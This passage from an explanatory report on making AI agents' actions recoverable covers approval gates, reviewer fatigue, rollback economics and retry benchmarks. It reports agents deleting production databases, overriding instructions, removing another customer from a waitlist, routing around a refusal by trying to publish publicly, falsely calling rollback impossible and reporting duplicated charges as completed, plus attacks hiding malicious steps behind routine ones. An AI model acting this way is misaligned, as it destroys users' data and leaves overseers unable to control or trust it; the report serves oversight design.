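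Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, an article on Prisma's own site, explains why nothing stopped the command. Prisma wiped the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, because the shadow database was meant to be wiped. Madden blames accidents like this on tools rather than agents, and recommends Prisma's new version, which has no shadow database. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but removing the automatic wipe does protect careless people and agents.

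The command emptied all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 saved comparisons, and its users, reviews and likes, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026). Prisma then began rebuilding the tables from an out-of-date description that lacked two of them, so those two didn't come back even as empty tables. The agent noticed the damage within minutes, stopped and told the developer, a better response than that of most agents in the file-deletion reports.

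Backups and data kept elsewhere restored most of the content, but the developer still had to rebuild parts of the site and refill the database. Both accounts rest on the developer's Reddit post, and neither includes exactly what stayed lost. The project was personal and not critical, so the harm was modest.

One mistaken command caused losses that called for different remedies. The developer could rewrite the comparisons from memory in an evening or two, but a visitor's review could come only from a backup or from the visitor. Calling the site "restored" would hide this difference, so after a partial recovery someone should list what came back exactly, what was rebuilt and what is still missing. Visitors whose reviews disappeared will want to know, even if the site looks normal.

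### Forty wrongly moved bookings

A batch of similar actions can also be partly undone. Suppose the hotel company's agent misreads a notice about building work and moves 40 bookings from the company's seaside hotel to its airport hotel. The booking system sends guests the address three days before they arrive, so most of them don't yet know about the change. The manager notices a week later.

For 25 of the bookings, the old room is still available and the guest has heard nothing, so the manager restores them exactly. For another 10, somebody else has taken the room, and the company books a similar one nearby for an extra 30 dollars each. The remaining 5 guests have already travelled and spent their holiday in a room beside a runway. The company pays each of them, say, 250 dollars.

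| Outcome | Bookings | Class | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored exactly | 25 | R1 | 0 dollars | Nothing |
| Rebooked nearby | 10 | R2 | 10 × 30 = 300 dollars | A different room from the one the guest chose |
| Guest has already travelled | 5 | R4 | 5 × 250 = 1,250 dollars | A spoiled holiday |
| Total | 40 | | 1,550 dollars | Residue in 15 bookings, or 37.5 percent |

The table leaves out staff time. It also counts what the company pays, which may be less than what the guests lost.

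Before such a batch runs, an overseer could label it by its worst item. The batch would then be R4 and the agent would have to ask first, which protects the five guests. But a batch of 4,000 moves with one guest at risk would get the same label, and the label doesn't show how much money to set aside.

The alternative is to label the batch by its expected loss. If there is a 2 percent chance that the whole batch is a mistake, the expected loss is 0.02 × 1,550 = 31 dollars, or about 78 cents per booking. This figure is useful for comparing batches and setting budgets, but it makes the batch look trivial and doesn't show that five guests account for more than four-fifths of the loss.

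The figure is also very sensitive to guesses. If one of the five missed a sister's wedding, the company might put that loss at 20,000 dollars instead of 250, though nobody can estimate it well. The total becomes 300 + 4 × 250 + 20,000 = 21,300 dollars, and the expected loss rises almost fourteenfold, from 31 dollars to 426.

The company should use the worst item to decide whether the agent must ask, and the expected loss to decide how much to reserve. Where possible, it should also split the batch. The harness can use arrival dates in the booking system to identify guests who might travel before anyone checks the agent's work. If the company usually finds such mistakes within a week, moves that could affect a guest within a week should wait for a person's approval. The agent could make the other 35 moves within a budget. Even if other guests took all 35 rooms, fixing the mistakes would cost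 35 × $30 = $1,050.

A limit on expected loss needs to apply to the running total. Otherwise an agent could do everything the batch did in 40 separate calls, each with an expected loss of 78 cents, and stay under a limit of one dollar per call.

The classes in the table also depend on how late the manager discovered the mistake. On the afternoon it happened, all 40 old rooms might still have been free, and no guest had travelled. A manager who finds that only part of a batch can still be undone should start with the guests who are about to leave home, since their bookings will soon be impossible to fix, and then secure the rooms that are still free.

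### When a costly reversal counts as irreversible

The manager should not automatically reverse every booking that can be reversed. A guest with an early flight may prefer the airport hotel. Let *H* be the harm if the mistake stands, *C* the cost of reversing it, and *R* the harm that remains after the reversal. Someone who chooses sensibly will limit the loss to

*L* = min(*H*, *C* + *R*).

Suppose the airport hotel would do 200 dollars' worth of harm to a guest's plans. Rebooking costs 30 dollars and leaves 10 dollars' worth of inconvenience, so it reduces the loss from 200 dollars to 40. If rebooking cost 500 dollars, it would still be possible, but the loss would stay at 200 because nobody should pay 500 to avoid it. For a guest who prefers the airport hotel, *H* is zero and even a free reversal would be a nuisance.

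The company pays *C*, but the guest suffers *H*, so the company should ask the guest how bad the mistake is. If the company decides not to reverse the mistake, it owes the guest compensation.

*C* should include the risk that the reversal does damage. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error.

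An overseer who is setting permissions can turn this into a rule. A costly reversal belongs with the irreversible ones if any of these is true:

- Nobody can state a limit to the cost beforehand.
- The limit is more than the responsible party has agreed to pay.
- The reversal and the remaining harm would together cost at least as much as leaving the mistake in place.
- The reversal would finish too late to prevent the harm that matters.
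- It would require other people to give up later work or money that they have good reason to keep.

Waghmare and Sufi would put some of these actions in R3 because recovery takes open-ended effort. The rule concerns permission, so the record can keep that class and also describe how to reverse the action, in case someone wants to do so after an accident. An action that the rule treats as irreversible needs little supervision if it does little harm, as with a routine meeting reminder.

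A Swedish television series shows how a loss can be repairable but happen too late to be repaired in time. The Tom's Hardware account mentioned earlier, in which an agent wiped a finished season, was probably wrong about the cause. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) attributes the claim to unnamed sources cited by the newspaper Aftonbladet, who said that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server that held the edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. On the first day, the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing of an AI agent, according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026).

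Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4 then investigated, blamed human error and a failed backup, and said no AI was involved. TV4 was judging its own programme, but it had investigated and admitted an embarrassing failure, so its account deserves more weight than the anonymous one. Some coverage still mixes the two accounts. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, gives TV4's explanation in the summary and the AI story in the text.

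Whoever deleted the season, the raw footage survived, so editors can make the episodes again. TV4's programme director said, "It's no problem, but of course it means we lose time". According to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), Aftonbladet put the lost work at hundreds of days, and the premiere moved from November 22 to 2027. Editors could not have redone the work in the five weeks left before the original date.

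An overseer deciding in October whether to let an agent delete files on that server should therefore have treated the finished edit as irreplaceable, even with all the footage safe on another disk. After the deletion, TV4 could no longer meet the deadline and had to either pay for a new edit or abandon a season it had already filmed.

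## Setting the level of oversight

Once an overseer has labelled an agent's tool calls, each label needs a treatment. Five treatments cover most cases:

- **Act freely.** The agent makes the call and the harness logs it.
- **Act and notify.** The agent makes the call and a person hears about it in time to undo it.
- **Act within a budget.** The agent may act as long as the possible cost stays below an amount that a person has set.
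- **Ask first.** The harness holds the call at an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person's consent.
- **Never act alone.** A named person makes the decision, and the agent at most prepares the action.

Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy follows this order from R0 to R4. Amazon Web Services' *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists only three tiers.

| Treatment | Waghmare and Sufi | AWS |
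|---|---|---|
| Act freely | R0, no effect | Low-risk and reversible actions |
| Act and notify | R1, restorable | Medium-risk actions |
| Act within a budget | R2, compensable | No such tier |
| Ask first | R2 without a budget, and R3, hard to recover | High-risk or irreversible actions |
| Never act alone | R4, irreversible | No separate tier |

The lists disagree most about actions in their middle categories. Under the AWS tiers, a booking that the company can cancel for a fee might count as medium-risk, in which case the agent would make it and tell someone. Under Waghmare and Sufi's policy, the agent would need a budget or a person's consent. A budget seems better for an agent that makes many such bookings, because it limits the total loss without requiring a person to approve each one.

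A notice helps only if its reader can act while the action can still be undone. A weekly summary is enough for edits to a file whose old versions are kept for a month, but it is useless for a cancelled hotel booking when another guest may take the room tonight.

### Government guidance from 2026

Singapore launched guidance on AI agents in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, revised it in May. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors that determine how much damage an error does. It suggests requiring approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also lists high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and purchases above a user-set amount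 as candidates for approval.

Taken literally, the example of sending communications would require a prompt before every email. IMDA lets each organisation decide where to put checkpoints. In one of its case studies, Dayos, which sells office automation software, chose its checkpoints by scoring each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it.

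- About 60 percent of requests, including password resets and requests for access, go to the agent without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix.
- The agent doesn't touch the last 10 percent, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

Dayos considers everything in the first group fully reversible, meaning an audit can correct errors without lasting damage. That is doubtful for access requests. If the agent gives the wrong employee access to a folder, an auditor can revoke the access two weeks later, but the employee may have read the files by then. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access in R3 and would have the agent ask every time.

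*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also says that the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Requests to delete logs should wait for a person's review, because most of the recovery methods described above depend on a log.

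An incident from the same year shows that it also matters whose approval the harness asks for. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted, and could not undo this. ASD (2026) responded by recommending that a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions. But an ordinary approval prompt would have gone to the user, who stood to gain from the removal. The business running the waiting list was better placed to protect the other customer.

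Users may also be poor at setting the rules. Among the first 94 participants in Yan's study, those who wrote their own permission rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who had to approve every action. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason to let users add to a company's approval gates but not remove them.

### Making an action recoverable before adding a gate

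An approval gate reduces the chance of a mistake, but the mistakes that get past the reviewer do as much damage as before. It is often better to first make the action easier to undo, then decide whether it still needs a gate.

| Measure | What it costs | What it can't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Save the earlier state and confirm the copy | Storage, and a short wait before each call | Payments, messages, and anything else the change sets off |
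| Delete softly, by hiding data now and erasing it later | Storage until the data is erased | Losses that nobody notices in time, and data that the company must erase at once |
| Delay the action | Time, which may be scarce | Mistakes that nobody looks for during the delay |
| Draft a message before sending it | Someone's time to read the draft | Mistakes the reader misses |
| Cap the amount | A prompt for each large but legitimate payment | Many small payments, unless the cap applies to the total |

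For the first measure, Waghmare and Sufi require the harness to confirm the copy before the agent acts and to record where the copy is. If the copy fails, the action returns to its higher class. Their software checks that someone has declared and confirmed a copy, but it doesn't make one or test whether it is complete.

Soft deletion and delay work better if someone uses the time to check for mistakes. For instance, before a company erases a storage volume, it can disconnect the volume and see whether any program stops working. Railway's 48-hour delay gives customers time to do this.

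None of these measures can undo a disclosure. Drafting and delay help only until the message is sent, and a cap on recipients only limits how many people learn the information. If a message could do serious harm, the check has to come before the agent sends it.

### When asking is worth the cost

Whether to ask is a comparison of expected costs, like the formula for injunctions. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, and *q* the chance that a reviewer catches the error. As in the section on rollback, *C* is the cost of reversing the action and *R* the harm that remains afterwards. If *V* is the cost of the review and the delay, the agent should ask when

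*p* × *q* × (*C* + *R*) > *V*.

If nobody can reverse the action, *C* is zero and *R* is the whole harm. *V* should include the loss when the reviewer refuses a correct action.

The hotel company might estimate that a routine review costs 1 dollar, including a minute of staff time and the guest's wait. Checking a storage volume takes longer and costs 10 dollars. Two studies described earlier give a rough range for *q*. Yan's participants stopped 60 percent of overreach when they approved every action, and Anthropic's testers refused about 5 percent of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. These figures can represent an attentive reviewer and a tired one, although the gap between them doesn't measure fatigue because the tasks were different. The other numbers in this table are invented.

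| Tool call | *p* | *C* + *R* (dollars) | *V* (dollars) | Value of asking an attentive reviewer (dollars) | Value of asking a tired reviewer (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the booking | 2% | 40 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Charges the card 400 dollars | 1% | 50 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Emails the guest | 2% | 200 | 1 | 2.40 | 0.20 |
| Deletes the storage volume | 5% | 20,000 | 10 | 600 | 50 |

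The agent shouldn't ask about the booking or the charge, because even an attentive reviewer would cost more than the errors they would prevent. It should ask about the deletion whether or not the reviewer is attentive. It should ask about the email only if the reviewer catches more than 1 / (0.02 × 200) = 25 percent of wrong emails.

Without review, the deletion's expected loss is 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000. An attentive reviewer reduces this to $400, but a tired one reduces it only to $950, so a positive result for the tired reviewer doesn't make the deletion safe.

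Soft deletion does much better. Suppose the hotel disconnects the volume for 30 days before erasing it. Staff notice 19 out of 20 wrong deletions in that time and reconnect the volume at a cost of 50 dollars, while the twentieth still costs 20,000. The average loss from a wrong deletion is then

0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,047.50 dollars.

Even with no reviewer, the expected loss is 0.05 × 1,047.50, or about 52 dollars, plus the cost of a month's storage. An attentive reviewer would save another 31 dollars and cost 10, so the hotel should do both.

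The 200 dollars for the email is an average over many harmless mistakes and a few terrible ones. When the agent wants to send a guest's details to an address that isn't on the booking, both *p* and the possible harm are much higher, so it would be wrong to rely on the average, and a person should decide.

### How reviewers tire

The calculation treats each prompt separately, but every prompt leaves the reviewer with less attention for later ones. Suppose 50 routine prompts before each deletion tire the reviewer enough to raise the deletion's expected loss from 400 to 950 dollars. Spread over the 50 prompts, the extra 550 dollars adds 11 dollars to the cost of each. Asking about a routine email then costs 12 dollars rather than 1, far more than the 2.40 dollars it saves.

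Turan (2026) simulated this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model gave each action a risk score, and those above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, who made no mistakes at first. After a set number of reviews, the reviewer's reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review until it reached 20 percent.

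| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Share sent to the reviewer under the safest policy | Dangerous actions let through under that policy | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, reviewing every action was less safe than reviewing about two-thirds of them. As Turan points out, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Nobody has yet fitted the fatigue curve to data from real people reviewing agents. The model also assumes too high a starting accuracy, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The exact shares are therefore of little use to an overseer, but it is plausible that reviewing fewer actions can be safer than reviewing all of them.

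An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In the simulation, the reviewer tired after 25 reviews. When the system sent 88 percent of routine actions for review, an attack with 50 harmless actions succeeded 40 percent of the time. When it sent 26 percent, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

The form of the approval request also matters. According to Anthropic, people using Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. Some of that difference must arise because plans are matters of taste, while most commands are routine. But a plan also shows what a series of actions is for, so carefully reviewing one plan that includes a deletion may be more useful than answering 20 prompts about its steps.

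IMDA suggests watching for reviewers who rarely refuse anything or who answer very quickly. Neither sign is conclusive, because reviewers also have little to refuse when the agent works well. A company can measure *q* more directly by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that looks dangerous, as Anthropic did with its testers.

### The value of waiting

The threshold so far assumes that a reviewer decides on the facts available at the time, but sometimes better facts will arrive soon. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this problem for natural land. Someone who leaves a valley alone today can still develop it next year, when they know more, but once they develop it they can't get the wild valley back if it turns out to be worth more wild.

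Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short proof that this flexibility is never worth less than nothing. For a storage volume, let *K* be the later benefit of keeping it and *D* the later benefit of deleting it, both still uncertain. The value of being able to learn before choosing is

E[max(*K*, *D*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*D*]) ≥ 0,

where E means the expected value. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the facts and then picks the better option. The second is the result for someone who has to pick the option that looks better on average.

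Suppose deleting another, less important volume would save the hotel 200 dollars in rent, but there is a 5 percent chance that the accounts department needs it and that losing it would cost 3,000 dollars. Deleting it now has an expected gain of 200 − 0.05 × 3,000 = 50 dollars, so deletion looks worthwhile on a simple calculation. If the hotel asks the accounts department first, it will delete the volume only when nobody needs it, and the expected gain rises to 0.95 × 200 = 190 dollars. Waiting for the answer is therefore worth 140 dollars, far more than a week's rent.

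This holds even if the hotel isn't cautious by temperament, because Fisher's proof works for a decision-maker who cares only about the average result. But the argument depends on learning something. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the chance to gather new information as a necessary condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If a request sits in a queue overnight and the reviewer then approves it without looking anything up, the delay gained nothing.

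Waiting can also have irreversible consequences, as in the earlier example of an agent that notices someone copying customer files at night. For such cases, the overseer should decide in advance what the agent may do if nobody answers. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default, and IMDA recommends refusing by default. Refusal suits most deletions and payments, but it would let the copying continue. The agent could instead have standing permission to block the account for an hour while it calls a person.

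### How often gates would interrupt

The cost of gating irreversible actions depends on how common they are. The best available estimate is still the 0.8 percent from Anthropic's February 2026 study of 998,481 tool calls. The figure has several weaknesses:

- Claude, Anthropic's own model, made the classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand.
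- The model judged each call in isolation, so it could miss a series of harmless-looking calls that together did something permanent.
- Some of the calls were probably tests or simulations with no real effects.
- The sample covers one company's customers, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where old versions are usually easy to keep.

The true share of irreversible actions could easily be several times higher for an agent that mostly writes to customers. For a coding agent, though, requiring human approval only for irreversible actions would probably interrupt people rarely.

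Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs and got a much less reassuring figure for a broader gate. The recordings came from two benchmarks, one that simulates customer service and one that plants malicious instructions in material an agent reads. The researchers counted where different rules would have made the agent stop and ask, without running it again. Of the runs, 1,209 were harmless and 949 contained planted instructions.

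A simple read/write rule would require the agent to ask before changing anything. In the harmless runs, this would have interrupted 1,895 of the 8,761 calls, or about one in five. The share is higher than Anthropic's 0.8 percent partly because the tasks often involved changing orders, bookings or accounts, and partly because the rule covers all changes, including those that someone could easily undo.

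The researchers compared this rule with their own session guard, whose decisions depend on what the agent has already read. An agent that has opened a confidential file could leak it through any later call that sends something out. The guard therefore treats every such call as R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) also argues for rules that take earlier steps into account, since each step may be permissible by itself.

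In 47 runs, the planted instructions achieved their goal, and the researchers could link 29 of these to a particular action.

| Rule | Harmful actions stopped for approval | Approval requests in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read/write rule | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits counted as ordinary reading | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |
| Earlier version that treated every web visit as irreversible | 29 of 29 | 1,911 |

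The guard caught 11 more harmful actions than the read/write rule, with only nine more requests. But the whole gain comes from how the guard treats web pages. An agent fetches a page by sending the page's address to an outside server, and an attacker can have the agent put stolen data in that address. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught no more harmful actions than the read/write rule.

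The last row suggests that tracking what the agent had read helped little in these tests. Treating every web visit as irreversible caught the same 29 actions with seven more requests. The difference in requests might be larger for an agent that browses the web all day and rarely opens anything confidential.

Stopping an action for approval also wouldn't have prevented it unless a person then refused it. If reviewers had caught 60 percent of the 29 actions, they would have prevented about 17, and if they had caught 5 percent, one or two. The recordings all come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and current models may fall for different attacks.

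Saving copies did little to reduce the number of requests. The researchers assumed that the harness could save a file before the agent added to it, and all 15 eligible files were restored exactly. This removed 14 requests from the attacked runs but only one from the harmless runs. A coding agent, which edits files constantly, would probably benefit more.

### Approving everything or only the irreversible few

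Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. In its data, newer users of Claude Code used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that with experience, people move from approving each step to watching and intervening. It expects compulsory approval to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

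Anthropic sells agents and benefits when people let them run, but the evidence on reviewers supports its conclusion about approving everything. It is less clear that experienced users are watching carefully. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing, while those who have switched off approvals have to interrupt it. Some of the rise in interruptions would therefore happen even if supervision did not improve.

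The more serious problem is that intervening takes time. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds through one request. Nobody watching the agent could have read the command, understood it and stopped it before it took effect. Watching works for a long series of edits that someone can roll back, but with a single irreversible call, people can only intervene usefully before the agent makes it.

This is the case for having only a few mandatory approval steps. If a company asks for approval only when an action could do serious and permanent harm, reviewers see few requests and have time to investigate each one. If it asks about everything, people look for ways to avoid the prompts. Zhong and colleagues found that in 80 of their 290 reports of damaged files, the user had let the agent act without asking, which turned off the important prompts along with the trivial ones.

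Anthropic's product takes a similar approach. Its automatic reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A firm gate has to apply to the effect, whichever tool the agent uses. Salerno and colleagues note that agents look for another route after a refusal. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website instead, and an automatic reviewer stopped it. A gate also shouldn't offer a "don't ask again" button, because one careless click would let the agent act without asking from then on.

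### Settings for the hotel's agent

The hotel manager can further reduce the number of prompts by narrowing what the agent may do alone. Suppose the agent fills in approved templates and sends them only to the address on the booking. If this cuts the chance of a wrong email from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, asking an attentive reviewer saves only 24 cents per email, so the agent no longer needs to ask.

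| Tool call | What the agent may do alone | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the booking | Make the change and notify staff, if the harness has saved the old entry and the old room is on hold | The old room would go back on sale at once |
| Charges the card 400 dollars | Charge up to 500 dollars to the card on the booking, within a daily limit for all guests | The charge exceeds either limit, or the agent can't refund it |
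| Emails the guest | Send an approved template to the address on the booking after a ten-minute delay | The agent wants to write its own text or use another address |
| Deletes the storage volume | Disconnect the volume, if a person has confirmed that nothing urgent depends on it | Always, before the permanent deletion 30 days later |

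## Testing that recovery works

The hotel's settings let the agent charge cards and disconnect a storage volume, on the assumption that the agent can refund the charges and staff can reconnect the volume. Both assumptions are untested until someone has tried a refund and a reconnection. Waghmare and Sufi want recovery claims that a test could prove wrong. Each record should state what the action affects, who has the authority to reverse it, what was saved beforehand, how the reversal works and under what conditions.

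An untested reversal can be costly. With the earlier figures, disconnecting a volume for 30 days before erasing it cuts the expected loss from 1,000 dollars to about 52, but a 10 percent chance that reconnecting fails raises it to about 147 dollars (0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 1,000).

Written procedures can fail too. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, ran a deletion on the wrong database server. The engineer stopped it a second or two after noticing, but about 300 gigabytes had already been deleted. The company had a procedure for daily backups, but finding and using the backups "failed completely", according to GitLab (2017).

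### Where a recovery can fail

| When the fault strikes | Example at the hotel | What a safe recovery needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | The request to charge the card never reaches the payment provider | Sending the request again |
| Halfway through | The booking system releases the old room, then fails before reserving the new one | Finding out which part happened, then finishing or undoing it |
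| After the change, before confirmation arrives | The provider charges the card, but its answer gets lost | Checking for the charge, or repeating the request with the same idempotency key |
| During the compensation | The harness crashes while refunding the guest | Finding out whether the refund went through before trying again |

The agent may see the same timeout error in the first three cases, although the right response is different in each.

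A crash during compensation can also leave a misleading log. In Perera and colleagues' procedure, the software marks an action as compensated only after the compensation finishes. If it crashes just before writing that mark, the log doesn't show whether the guest got the refund, and running the rollback again could refund the guest twice.

### The UndoBench results

*UndoBench* measures recovery separately from ordinary competence. The researchers ran each task twice from the same starting point, once undisturbed and once with a single fault. If an agent fails the undisturbed run, its failure in the other run reveals little about recovery. Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if the undisturbed run in pair *i* succeeds and 0 otherwise, and let *F*ᵢ record the same for the run with the fault. The recovery rate is then

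Σ *C*ᵢ*F*ᵢ / Σ *C*ᵢ,

the share of runs with a fault that succeeded, among tasks the agent could otherwise do. Software checked the final state and a log of every outside change, so a renewed subscription counted as a failure if the customer had paid twice.

The main study used 2,880 pairs of runs across 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or paging an engineer. Each pair matched an undisturbed run with one in which a confirmation was lost. Agents succeeded in 83.5 percent of the undisturbed runs but recovered in only 46.7 percent of the matching runs with a fault.

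| Recovery method | Recovery rate | Trials with a duplicated outside effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry, up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Local journal of the agent's changes | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The journal helped little because it couldn't show whether the server had carried out the request.

Only three of the 12 workflows used a server that honoured idempotency keys. In those three, every task that the agent could do recovered without duplicates, and recovery for wire transfers rose from 65 to 100 percent. Another three workflows were safe for other reasons, such as a database that rejected a repeated structural change. In the remaining six, the server ignored the key, and in five of those every retry produced a duplicate. An overseer who checks only whether the agent sends keys would not learn whether the server honours them.

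The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are far weaker than the models most companies would now choose. The researchers later added two commercial models.

| Model | Success without a fault | Recovery with blind retry | Recovery with keys | Duplicates with blind retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 33.3% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

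The newer models recovered less often than the small ones, so a better model evidently doesn't fix a bad retry rule. When the servers in all 12 workflows honoured keys, the commercial models' recovery rate rose from 33.2 to 97.2 percent, and no trial produced a duplicate. The 21 remaining failures came from empty or invalid model responses, 17 of them before the agent had called any tool.

The researchers also moved the fault to other points in four of the workflows, again with the commercial models.

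| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with a key, where honoured | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check first, then retry if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Faults that interrupted an operation halfway were the hardest to recover from. Checking the system's state before continuing worked only for a cloud deployment, where a query showed that the new version was already running and the software just had to direct traffic to it. In a Git workflow, the interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked every later attempt. In a storage workflow, the query didn't show the half-finished upload.

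The tests of lost confirmations also favored checking first, because the change had always gone through. On seven of the 12 workflows the check returned no answer, so the software did nothing, and this counted as recovery. If the request had been lost instead, doing nothing would have left the task unfinished.

*UndoBench* has no results for faults during compensation, so a company has to test those itself.

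### Stronger models and delayed requests

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine more recent models in 25,930 runs and found that they handled a lost confirmation much better. The six strongest, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in only 0.5 percent of runs, because they nearly always checked whether it had gone through before retrying.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested in both studies, so the retry rule probably explains more of the difference than the model does. When Li added software that retried automatically, before the model received any error, the duplicate rate across all the faults in that experiment rose to about 50 percent. Many programs that use online services retry like this by default, so an overseer should find out whether the agent's harness does.

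Li also told the agents to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, the duplicate rate rose from 12 to 22 percent on faults that a check could resolve. Most of the increase came from the weaker models.

Checking before resending doesn't prevent duplicates when the original request is delayed. The agent finds nothing and sends the request again, and then both take effect. The same six models produced duplicates in 56 percent of these runs. They also did so in 74 percent of runs where the network delivered one request twice, and in those runs no error indicated the problem.

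Li proves that no amount of care can fully solve the problem of delayed requests by checking alone. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within time *T* if its request is lost, which means that it must send the request again by then. Now suppose the request isn't lost but takes effect after a delay δ, and that a lookup shows changes only after a lag λ. If

δ > *T* + λ,

the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had been lost, so it sends the request again and creates a duplicate. Waiting helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited up to an hour before checking avoided both duplicates and omissions in 84 percent of runs, which took 50 minutes on average. Putting keys on every request achieved 94 percent in a minute and a half.

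A poor lookup can be worse than none. Agents with no way to check usually asked a human operator, and the strongest models produced duplicates in 13 percent of runs with a fault. That rate was about 30 percent when agents could check, and they trusted the result.

The agents' own reports were little help in finding duplicate charges. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of them. A recovery test should therefore count the charges on the card.

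### A lost confirmation on the hotel's charge

Suppose that the hotel agent charges the guest's card 400 dollars and the answer gets lost.

| Step | At the payment provider | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests the charge | The provider charges the card 400 dollars | Nothing yet |
| The connection drops | The charge stands | A timeout error |
| The agent sends a new request without a key | The provider charges another 400 dollars | A successful charge |
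| The agent finishes the task | The guest has paid 800 dollars | One failure, then one success |

This looks like a successful recovery to the agent. Li counts a duplicate charge even if the agent later reverses it, because the customer was still charged twice.

Listing the guest's recent charges and checking them for this booking's reference would have settled the matter. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, recommends attaching such a reference to each payment so that the merchant can recognise the payment later.

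Stripe's *Search* warns merchants not to search for a charge immediately after making it, because new data normally takes up to a minute to become searchable, and longer during an outage. If the agent searched two seconds after the timeout, it could miss the first charge and charge the guest again. Stripe's lists don't have this delay.

If the list shows the charge, the agent can go on to the email. If the list is empty, the first request may still be on its way, so the harness should repeat it with the same key and details, which Stripe supports for 24 hours. After that, the harness should stop retrying and have a person find out what happened, because Stripe may have deleted its record of the key and the same request could charge the card again.

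Even with the right key, repeating a request doesn't always show whether the charge went through. If Stripe's server fails during the charge, Stripe stores the error and returns it every time the request is repeated with that key. The hotel then has to look up the payment.

### When an agent says that recovery is impossible

In July 2025, a company nearly lost its data because an AI agent gave it wrong information about recovery. SaaStr, which runs a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database, even though SaaStr had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. The database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

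Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He then reported, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data "manually", which may just mean that he started the rollback himself.

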